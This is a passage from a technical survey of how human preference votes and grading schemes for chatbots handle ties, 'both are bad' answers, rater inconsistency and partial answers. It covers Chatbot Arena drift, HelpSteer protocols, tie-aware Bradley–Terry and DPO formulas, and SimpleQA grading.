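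Another possibility is that early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones were sceptics. The table compares the main result with results for the same voters over time and for newcomers only.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points | 1,260,967 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points | 365,074 |
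| The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 points | 11,642 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 344,524 |

If only the mix of visitors had changed, the second and third rows would be close to zero. The third is the strictest comparison but the least precise, with a standard error of 0.68 points. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher than newcomers in 2023 from their first vote (last row), so practice on the site cannot be the whole explanation either. But a "voter" is a scrambled network address, so an office can count as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two.

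Seeing a single strong model did not make people harsher in their next vote. In the tweet experiment, by contrast, the preceding tweets strongly affected the labels, but those labellers had read a run of similar items rather than one pair of answers. Chen and colleagues think that standards rise slowly, as people gain experience with AI in general. Models on Arena improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

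Rising expectations fit these figures well, but because the average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line, anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well. For example, regular visitors may have learned which questions models tend to get wrong. The votes end in August 2024, and models have changed so much since then that the monthly rate may no longer apply.

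### Frozen reference models

If standards drift for all models alike, evaluators can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Before the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated each month's drift using only pairs without that model, and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

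Suppose a company finds that "both are bad" votes on its chatbot have risen from 15% to 22% since the spring. If the share for frozen reference models rose from 17% to 24% over the same months, the increase doesn't suggest that the chatbot got worse. If the references rose only to 20%, 4 points of the chatbot's 7-point increase remain unexplained.

The correction works whatever caused the drift, so it is useful in practice but provides weak evidence about the cause. If everyone had started asking harder questions, subtracting the references would have removed that effect too. Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because frozen models still face new prompts every day. An evaluator could put the half-refusal, the price slip and the loop into every month's batch. If labellers accept the half-refusal less often in June than in January,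 the text cannot have caused the change. The labellers may come to recognise it, though, so the evaluator would need several versions.

Chen and colleagues also advise against removing all drift and suggest publishing both the raw and corrected figures. If people now need more from a chatbot, a lower acceptance rate is accurate because the chatbot no longer satisfies them.

### What a tie means

Many rating systems treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that ties reflect the question more than the models' relative strength. For example, a weak model and a strong one will probably give the same correct answer when asked for the boiling point of water.

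Researchers used about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets to test whether draws are good evidence that two models have equal ability. Going through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the ratings so far and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update after every draw, which should have made the predictions worse if draws were good evidence. Instead, accuracy improved slightly in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the researchers still tested the predictions on draws. With Bradley–Terry ratings of search-based models, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

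Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for questions rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were slightly less common only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, from January 2026, seems to contradict this. It examines 34 pairs of Arena models, each with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of those votes. Across all 34 pairs, those with more one-sided votes tended to have lower tie rates, with a correlation of −0.575.

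One difference is that Tang and colleagues analysed single votes, while the later paper compares averages for whole pairs of models. Averaging over hundreds of prompts largely cancels out the effect of easy and hard questions, which makes the effect of the models' closeness easier to see. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Tang and colleagues also calculated draw rates for groups of votes with similar rating gaps, where a doubling of the rate should have been visible.

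The range of the gaps probably matters more. In the largest dataset Tang and colleagues used, the higher-rated model won only about 61% to 62% of the decided votes. In the typical pair in the later paper, the better model won 82%. The indecision model from psychophysics shows why this matters. Suppose voters call a tie when they perceive a difference between −0.4 and 0.4, and the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 1.

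| Decided votes won by the stronger model | Predicted ties |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 63% | 30% |
| 82% | 25% |

Ties become clearly less common among unequal models but hardly change with the gap among closely matched ones, so Tang and colleagues could easily have found almost no effect. The observed difference between 21.1% and 11.4% is larger than this example predicts, but its true size is uncertain because only six of the 34 pairs were close.

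### Ties that include "both are bad"

The two papers also seem to count different votes as ties. Arena has two buttons for people who don't pick a winner, but Tang and colleagues mention only wins and draws, with draws making up roughly 30% to 40% of each dataset. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), 20.5% of 5,103 single-question votes on search-based models were ties and 11.4% were "both are bad". Only the sum, 31.9%, falls within the 30% to 40% range, so Tang and colleagues almost certainly combined the two buttons.

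*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* does not specify how it treated "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena. Its tie rate is low, and it lists ties and "both are bad" votes separately when it describes a dataset of votes on code, which suggests that it counted only ordinary ties. But the low rate could also come from its many one-sided pairs.

Counting ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes together can hide opposite trends, because two good answers are more likely on easy questions and two bad ones are less likely. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy, single-question English prompts, compared with 17.2% on all single-question prompts. The figure of 1.37 for very easy questions is therefore probably too low for ordinary ties. Tang and colleagues found no clear pattern for medium-difficulty questions, which could mean that difficulty has no effect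 there or that two effects cancel out.

How often voters choose "both are bad" depends on how good the two models are as well as how close they are in quality. Among the pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, that option made up 20.4% of votes on the weakest third and 14.5% on the strongest third.

Similar wording may explain some ties better than similar quality does. Bakshi and colleagues found that ties made up 44% of votes between two versions of the same model, 43% between two sizes of the same model, and 35% between unrelated models. Most of the difference remained when they compared pairs of models whose scores were equally close. Related models probably give similar answers, so voters have less to choose between.

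### How ties move ratings

When a rating system counts every undecided vote as half a win for each side, models look more alike if voters choose "both are bad" more often. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decided votes. If 70% of all votes are decided, it scores 61.7% overall. If more "both are bad" votes reduce the decided share to 56%, it scores 59.3%. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of the decided votes.

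Chen and colleagues count both kinds of undecided vote this way in their own ratings. When they left ties out, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.999. The order of the models is therefore fairly stable, but the size of a model's lead depends on how often people decline to choose.

Counting each tie as half a win makes small leads harder to detect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a fairly close pair had a margin of 13.3 points above an even split when ties were left out and 10.5 points when they were counted this way. The number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the smaller margin requires about 60% more votes.

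How ties are coded can also change a research finding. Bakshi and colleagues found that non-tied votes between two versions of a model were more one-sided than the versions' ratings predicted, as if the rating gap were 37% larger. Counting ties as half wins reduced that figure to 19%.

### An automated judge that rarely calls a tie

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same 5,103 pairs of answers. It declared a tie in 4.25% of them, while people had declined to pick a winner in 31.9%. When people had chosen a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one about 66% of the time. By subtraction, when people had pressed "tie" or "both are bad", it seems to have called a tie only about 9% of the time and picked a winner in the rest.

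GPT-4.1's answer format probably contributed. Its instructions offered "A", "B" and "Tie" but not "both are bad", and defined a tie as two answers with the same sources and nearly identical information. They also told the model to start by explaining why each answer was correct. A judge following that instruction could hardly conclude that both answers had failed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 tends to avoid ties or was applying a narrow definition of one. An evaluator could test this by giving it Arena's four answer options and removing the instruction about correctness.

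### Rating the same exchange twice

Vote records show how answers change across a large public, but rarely show one person judging the same text twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or about 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

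In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In another case, the model only repeated the user's question about the end of the world, and the same person scored that reply 47 once and 1 another time.

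These 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical exchanges got similar scores. The 20% figure is also doubtful, because an appendix reports that 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity were inconsistent. The average difference across all the paper's pairs, 23.7 points, fits the higher rate better. If only 20% of pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

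A changed score is not always a mistake, because the researchers matched the prompt, reply and model but not the earlier conversation. For example, "You're welcome!" may deserve a high score after useful advice and a low one after wrong advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They made an overall judgment after considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

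| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement, such as not reading the reply | 4 | A repeated prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

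A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion to report, like those Converse described in 1964. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers take this as some support for their categories, but the result follows largely from their decision that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that scores do not reveal what a person was thinking.

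The greeting also shows how an answer format can create meaningless data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators have to rate such exchanges even when the content gives them no basis for a preference. If the form accepts only a number, an annotator who finds nothing to judge still has to enter a 10, a 50 or a 100. A "nothing to judge" button might have caught these cases. The repeated prompt called for a button for broken replies or a more careful reader.

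The researchers found similar inconsistencies in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They compared 281 pairs of ratings, each from one person who had rated two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the pairs, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

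### Objections to the evidence on non-attitudes

Inattention may explain some of the inconsistencies, but probably not all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies also appear among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. They also suggest that the person who gave the repeated prompt a 47 did not read it carefully. The cause matters in practice because evaluators can replace careless labellers, but training won't help if people simply have no preference about a prompt such as "Hello".

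Errors would average out over many labels if people were as likely to score too high as too low. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers also simulated five-person panels for each prompt. Drawing panels only from the more consistent raters, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent raters changed it on 11.

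That argument depends on the measure of consistency, which compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. But a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, which a careful rater should score differently. Someone who rates everything in the theme 90 would look both very consistent and very strict, which could produce part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings.

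Some may object that better statistical models could account for the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that different causes of noise need different remedies. A preference that changes with the wording still contains some information, but no model can recover a preference that the rater never had. They also argue that repeating questions need not be too expensive, since repeating 5% of the items adds only about 5% to the cost. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they harm the models trained on those datasets.

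Other retests suggest that stability depends on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only "much better" choices to test their models.

Two different groups could produce that 68%. If everyone has a settled preference but departs from it in one choice out of five, the two answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If 36% of choices are completely firm and the other 64% are coin flips, the answers will match 36 + 32 = 68% of the time. A single retest cannot distinguish these groups, and with only 75 comparisons the true figure could be more than 10 points higher or lower. A third session would help, because people with firm preferences would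 keep giving the same answer.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Yet different people agreed only weakly about how similar the meanings were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Each person may have had a stable idea of similarity that others did not share.

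### Comparisons that the records do not allow

Every Arena voter in the log saw the same four buttons, so the log does not show which answer people who pressed "both are bad" would have picked if forced to choose. The steady ranking in 2024 reflects only the votes of people who still chose a winner. Those who stopped choosing might have favoured the stronger model just as often, or they might have found the two answers hardest to tell apart.

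Comparing votes before and after a redesign would be only a partial substitute. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, during which the company launched a new interface. New models and new visitors arrived in the same months, so a change in the votes could have several causes. Vote records also leave out visitors who read both answers and left without voting, and a new layout could change which visitors do this.

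Non-attitudes raise the same difficulty. The 25 cases show that people score greetings erratically, but they don't show how many people would have used a "nothing to judge" button, because PRISM did not test one on a random half of its participants. Some people might also have used the button to skip replies they could have judged.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. Researchers would first show some people stronger AI and others weaker AI on similar tasks, then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of answers. Each person would pick the better answer and say separately whether each one was acceptable. If people who had seen the stronger AI accepted fewer answers but picked the same winners, the result would support the threshold model much more strongly than the vote log can.

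Arena could test how its "both are bad" button affects votes by hiding it from a small random share of visitors. The company now reports more than 82 million votes, so hiding the button from one visitor in a hundred would soon provide enough data. If visitors without the button who pick a winner favour the stronger model as often as those with it, the people who reject both answers probably have the same preferences as everyone else. A split closer to even would mean that many of them have no preference.

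## Preference-labelling protocols and what training does with the answers

Developers who collect comparisons to train a model decide which answers labellers can give and then which of those answers to use in training. Published protocols differ most in the options for a labeller who doesn't want to pick a winner.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven buttons to build two public training datasets for the chipmaker NVIDIA. MultiPref, the dataset in which *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with experts, has a five-point scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref.

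Two teams collected comparisons for evaluation instead. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, asked 1,915 people to compare computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, used human judges to check an automatic scorer of reasoning problems.

| Protocol | To pick a side | If the outputs are equal | If both are bad | Use of the undecided answers |
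|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better" | No button | "Neither response is valid" | Removed before training |
| MultiPref | Two strengths for each side | Tie | No button | *ResponseRank* ignores ties |
| Indian-language speech | A or B | "Both Good" | "Both Bad" | Apparently dropped or split in the ranking |
| Reasoning audit | A or B | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | Half a win for each side |

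### Forced preferences in the HelpSteer datasets

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look closely at small differences. Annotators could decline to choose only if both responses were so bad that picking the better one was pointless. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 to 3, and the researchers averaged the three scores closest together.

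Even though annotators had to choose a side, 22% of the pairs ended in a tie because annotators disagreed and their average rounded to zero. The researchers left those pairs out of training. Agreement on the raw answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.88 after they removed outlying answers, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs that averaged zero. Because the higher figure covers only the answers left after this filtering, it is not evidence that forcing a choice makes people agree.

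The forced answers contained information that the ratings lacked. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. An "equally good" button might have hidden some of those preferences.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one annotator chose "Neither response is valid". Pairs with more annotators are therefore more likely to be removed. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of choosing that option, a pair has a 27% chance of removal with three annotators and a 41% chance with five. The rule also removes the pairs in which annotators had explicitly marked both responses as failures.

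Annotators at two companies used the same buttons differently. Scale AI's annotators, who judged general, scientific and coding tasks, mostly gave clear verdicts, with ratings peaking near "better" on each side of the scale. Translated's annotators judged the multilingual tasks, and their verdicts clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar answers. Because the two groups judged different pairs, the data cannot separate these explanations.

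### A locked verdict and a merged button

In the speech study, listeners heard two recordings of a sentence and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The software locked this answer before showing six more questions, with the same four options, about qualities such as intelligibility, expressiveness and noise. Listeners therefore gave their overall verdict before the detailed questions could influence it, and they couldn't change it later to match their other answers.

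Locking does not prevent influence in the other direction, because someone who has just committed to A may favour A on the details too. Anand and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the preferred system from the six detailed answers, and it was right 86.1% of the time on languages outside its training data. They interpret this as evidence that listeners use stable criteria, but the verdict would also be easy to predict if listeners adjusted their detailed answers to fit it.

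The study collected "Both Good" and "Both Bad" separately, but the analysis made little use of the difference. For the prediction, the researchers gave model A a 1 on a quality if it was better or both were good, and a 0 if it was worse or both were bad. A pair of equally noisy recordings therefore got the same code as a pair in which model A's was noisier. The published win rates in the ranking average almost exactly 50% when weighted by the number of comparisons. This suggests that each counted comparison added one win in total, and that "Both Good" and "Both Bad" therefore had the same effect on the ranking, whether the researchers dropped these answers or split the win between the two models.

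The reasoning audit recorded two different judgments as one answer. Its judges saw the correct answer and could press "Both bad / cannot judge" if both responses were wrong or malformed, or if they couldn't judge the item reliably. Of 1,500 comparisons, 36.5% were ties and 8.3% got this combined answer. On questions with a misleading hint, judges used it for 36 of 250 pairs. Those 36 could reflect wrong responses, which would call for work on the models, or questions the judges couldn't make sense of, which would call for work on the test. The judges also recorded their confidence, but this doesn't separate the two cases, because someone can be as confident that a question is unanswerable as that both responses are wrong.

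This was a minor problem for the audit, because Sun and colleagues only wanted to know whether people and the scorer ranked the systems alike. It would be more serious in training data. Two looping replies are strong evidence about what a model should avoid, but an unanswerable prompt is no evidence about either reply. If both cases have the same label, a developer can only keep both or discard both.

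The question also affected how often judges used the button. All 124 uses came from the 1,000 comparisons about accuracy in a single condition. Judges never used it in the other 500, where they compared how well systems did across several related answers. This may be because a system rarely fails on every answer in a set, but asking which system is more reliable may also have led judges to judge the systems only against each other.

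### How two loops can teach the same lesson as two good answers

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that is larger when its scores fit the labels badly. If r is the score of an answer, the Bradley–Terry loss for one labelled pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences and calls a reward model a proxy rather than "an absolute measurement device". The table applies the formula to two pairs of packing lists. The last column shows how strongly training pushes the chosen score up and, equally, the rejected score down.

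| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good lists | 6 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Two loops | −5 | −6 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Subtracting 11 from both scores in the top row gives the bottom row, so the difference between the scores is the same in each. Training therefore pushes up the winning loop's score exactly as much as the winning good list's. If labellers choose between the loops at random, these pushes cancel out over many labels and the reward model learns to score the loops equally, just as it would with two perfect lists.

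Other comparisons can supply part of the missing information. When a looping output loses to a proper list, training lowers its score, and because one network scores every answer, what it learns about repetition can carry over to other prompts. This depends on labellers often seeing broken outputs next to working ones. If every model loops on a prompt, the comparisons for that prompt never show how bad the loops are.

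The missing absolute level of quality doesn't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, but it matters when a system has to decide whether the best answer is good enough to show anyone. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that a developer who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one may be keeping only the least bad.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model, has the same gap. It scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than before training. If training makes both loops ten times as likely, or a tenth as likely, the difference between their scores stays the same, and so does the loss.

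### Dropping or splitting ties

Most developers drop ties. Ties make up 26.3% of the annotations in the part of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* uses, and it excludes them from both training and testing. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 also discarded pairs of similar answers. A reward model trained this way has no examples of answers of equal quality. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which introduces a method for training video generators, reports that the ordinary loss often leads to sizeable score gaps between tied videos.

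When several people label the same pair, developers also need a rule for split votes. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair, and the two experts gave different answers about half the time. *Whose Gold?* tested several rules on the same labels. When every split became a tie, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners in 2.5% of the pairs. When a split went to response A if anyone had chosen it, and otherwise to response B, the figure was 29.8%.

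If developers instead split a tie into two half-wins, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart, so training pulls the scores together. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with splitting them for AI systems that learn to predict simple puzzle games. Neither method was consistently better, and the differences were small and mostly within the margin of error. A program declared a tie when two predictions had exactly the same error, so the result may not apply to ties declared by people, which can have several meanings.

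### Formulas for ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. In both, a = exp(s_A) and b = exp(s_B), where s is a competitor's score, and ν controls how common ties are. Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967:

P(A beats B) = a/(a + νb)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab/((a + νb)(b + νa))

They assumed that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, much as in the indecision model from psychophysics. Davidson's model, from 1970, is

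P(A beats B) = a/(a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab)/(a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. Setting ν to 1 in Rao and Kupper's formulas, or to 0 in Davidson's, removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model again. The table uses the values that Chen, Yang and colleagues chose, which are 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson. With these values, equal competitors tie half the time.

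| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: stronger side wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: stronger side wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

In September 2024, Chen, Yang and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

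Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With either tie formula, the translations were about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the gain was that the trained model stayed closer to its starting point.

The tie formulas also made the trained models better at recognising ties. After ordinary training on clear pairs, a translation model correctly classified 87.1% of new clear pairs but only 33.1% of new ties. After Rao–Kupper training with ties, it correctly classified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties. *Reward Lightning* reports that a loss with a term for ties kept the scores of tied videos close together while preserving large gaps where one video clearly won.

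The model still can't learn from these formulas whether a tied pair was good or bad, because they use only the gap between the two scores. If both outputs in a tied pair are loops, the optimum under DPO is for the model to keep producing them in the same proportion to each other as before training, no matter how often it produces either one.

Tie formulas also assume that an undecided answer means the two sides are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) makes this point about comparisons of individual features, where the most common outcome is that nobody mentions the feature, which can mean that it didn't matter rather than that the two items were alike in it. "Cannot judge" likewise fits the formulas badly, because someone who doesn't understand two pieces of code has not found them equal.

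### Recording whether an answer is good enough

A reject-all button can supply the missing level if developers train on it instead of using it to clean the data. Rho and Lee treat rejection as a competitor with a fixed score of zero. The score of an answer is then

R = log(share who choose it / share who reject everything)

If 49% of labellers choose each of two good packing lists and 2% reject both, each list scores log(0.49/0.02), or 3.2. If 5% choose each of two loops and 90% reject both, each loop scores −2.9. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives an even split in both cases. When labellers can reject both, a score of zero marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable for that prompt, so a strict factual question and a casual request can have different standards.

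Rho and Lee tested the idea with a small language model that was meant to continue film reviews in a positive tone. When the system generated 32 continuations and picked the best, it accepted 210 unacceptable texts. When it generated two batches of 16 and used a stricter cut-off, it accepted 63, and average quality fell only slightly. However, a program simulated all the labels, and both figures come from the same kind of reward model. The experiment shows that a cut-off can be useful once the scores have a zero, but Rho and Lee did not compare labels collected with and without a reject button.

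The formula also handles similar answers badly. If half of labellers would reject a single borderline reply, it predicts that only a third will reject both when an identical copy appears beside it, even though a copy gives people no reason to be more accepting. Rho and Lee consider the approximation tolerable for their setting but say that closely related answers would need a more complex model, and two loops can be almost identical.

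Asking "Is this reply acceptable?" about each output avoids that problem. It also records that a loop is unacceptable when the other output is a good list, which a reject-all button can't do because it applies only when both outputs are bad. The format is close to the dual-response design used with shoppers, except that the second question covers both outputs, not just the winner. Labellers can still say which of two good replies is better, a preference that a "both good" option would hide.

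Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two cut-offs, which sort answers into bad, normal and good. They need two because their reward model gives each answer an average score and a spread, to represent disagreement. Comparisons alone leave both the zero and the unit of measurement undetermined. Suppose the cut-offs are at 0 and 1, and an answer has a 90% chance of passing the lower one and a 30% chance of passing the higher one. On a normal curve these chances correspond to 1.28 and −0.52 standard deviations, so

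spread = (1 − 0)/(1.28 + 0.52) ≈ 0.55

average = 0 + 0.55 × 1.28 ≈ 0.71

The method consistently beat its competitors on four real datasets, but its quality labels came from other reward models and AI judges because existing preference data often lack such labels. Fang and colleagues also placed the cut-offs at fixed percentiles of the scores, so "bad" meant among the worst answers in that dataset. If most of the answers were loops, some loops would count as normal. People asked whether each answer was acceptable could reject any number of them.

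Wang and colleagues found that combining HelpSteer2's human ratings of each response with comparisons improved reward models' results on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0%, and the best result from comparisons alone was 92.7%. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7%. Because RewardBench tests only rankings, these results don't show whether the model's scores also separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss preserves the overall level of the scores learned from the ratings during the later training on comparisons.

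Written reasons can carry the same information, since an annotator can note that both lists repeat one sentence, but a reward model trained only on scores does not use the note. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to write the reason before giving its verdict. It reached 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% when trained to give only the verdict. The reasons are still useful to people checking the labels.

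These additions take time. In the full HelpSteer3 task, annotators give each response five ratings, explain each helpfulness rating in at least 50 words, and explain their preference in at least 10 more. That is at least 110 words per pair, while two questions about acceptability would add only two clicks. Standards of acceptability can also drift, as they seem to have done on Arena, so a reward model trained on several years of such labels would learn a mix of old and new standards.

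### The case for plain forced pairs

With two buttons, labellers can work quickly and don't need to agree on what "acceptable" means. Every answer fits the Bradley–Terry loss directly, so developers don't need a formula for ties or a rule for "both bad". Labellers also have no easy way to avoid a hard comparison, and the dot experiment suggested that forced guesses can be better than chance.

Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it helps to know which pairs labellers are undecided about, even if a developer plans to drop those answers. In their test of ordinary DPO, each tied pair still had a winner, the translation with the slightly higher automatic score, and including those pairs made the model worse. A forced choice records a similar winner when a labeller sees almost no difference. Developers can identify such pairs without a tie button by collecting several forced answers,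 as in HelpSteer2, but they then pay for at least three judgments per pair instead of one.

The usefulness of a reject button depends on how often outputs fail. Rho and Lee suggest that a plain Bradley–Terry model may be enough if labellers almost never reject everything, and that developers should improve the model that generates the outputs if labellers do so very often. A developer could estimate the rejection rate by adding the button to a random share of comparisons. The trial should include some pairs in which both outputs are known to be loops, because labellers who overlook the button would make failures seem rarer than they are.

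## Capability-grading protocols for partly right, partly refused and broken outputs

Developers mostly train models on comparisons, but people who want to know what a model can do usually expect a figure such as "70% correct". To produce one, evaluators sort each output into a category and decide which categories count as success. Several published schemes have a category between right and wrong, but they differ in what belongs there, and few have one for broken outputs. Many of these schemes now use an AI grader to pick the category.

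### Factual answers

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) have a language model compare each answer with a reference answer and assign one of three grades. An answer is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. Any contradiction, even a hedged one, makes it "incorrect". For example, Wout Weghorst is the right answer to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, but a reply that names him and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. An answer is "not attempted" if it leaves out some or all of the reference answer but contradicts none of it.

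The price slip is incorrect by these definitions, because $79.20 contradicts $81.60. A loop of irrelevant text in response to a factual question would probably be graded "not attempted", the same as an honest "I don't know". The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also explicitly put empty outputs under "not attempted". Evaluators usually want models to decline when unsure, and many scores reward this. A model that breaks down on questions it would have got wrong can therefore look more careful than it is.

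Partly right answers are harder to grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and revised the grader's instructions. One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia" alone is graded "incorrect", but a reply that gives Malia and admits to being unsure about the other daughter is "not attempted". A reply that lists several possible pairs of names without choosing one is also "not attempted", so that models can't gain by listing guesses. Under the shorter instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer is "incorrect" and one too vague to make a factual claim is "not attempted". Two teams can therefore report different SimpleQA results for the same partial answers.

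The original instructions also required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead gave many questions an acceptable range, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a reference answer of 8,282. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4% at that step. The ranges suit facts that sources report slightly differently, but they would work poorly for the price slip. Its total is 2.9% too low, so it would fail under the 1% margin the researchers used for medium-sized quantities but pass under the 5% margin they used for very large ones.

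Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8. Their main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

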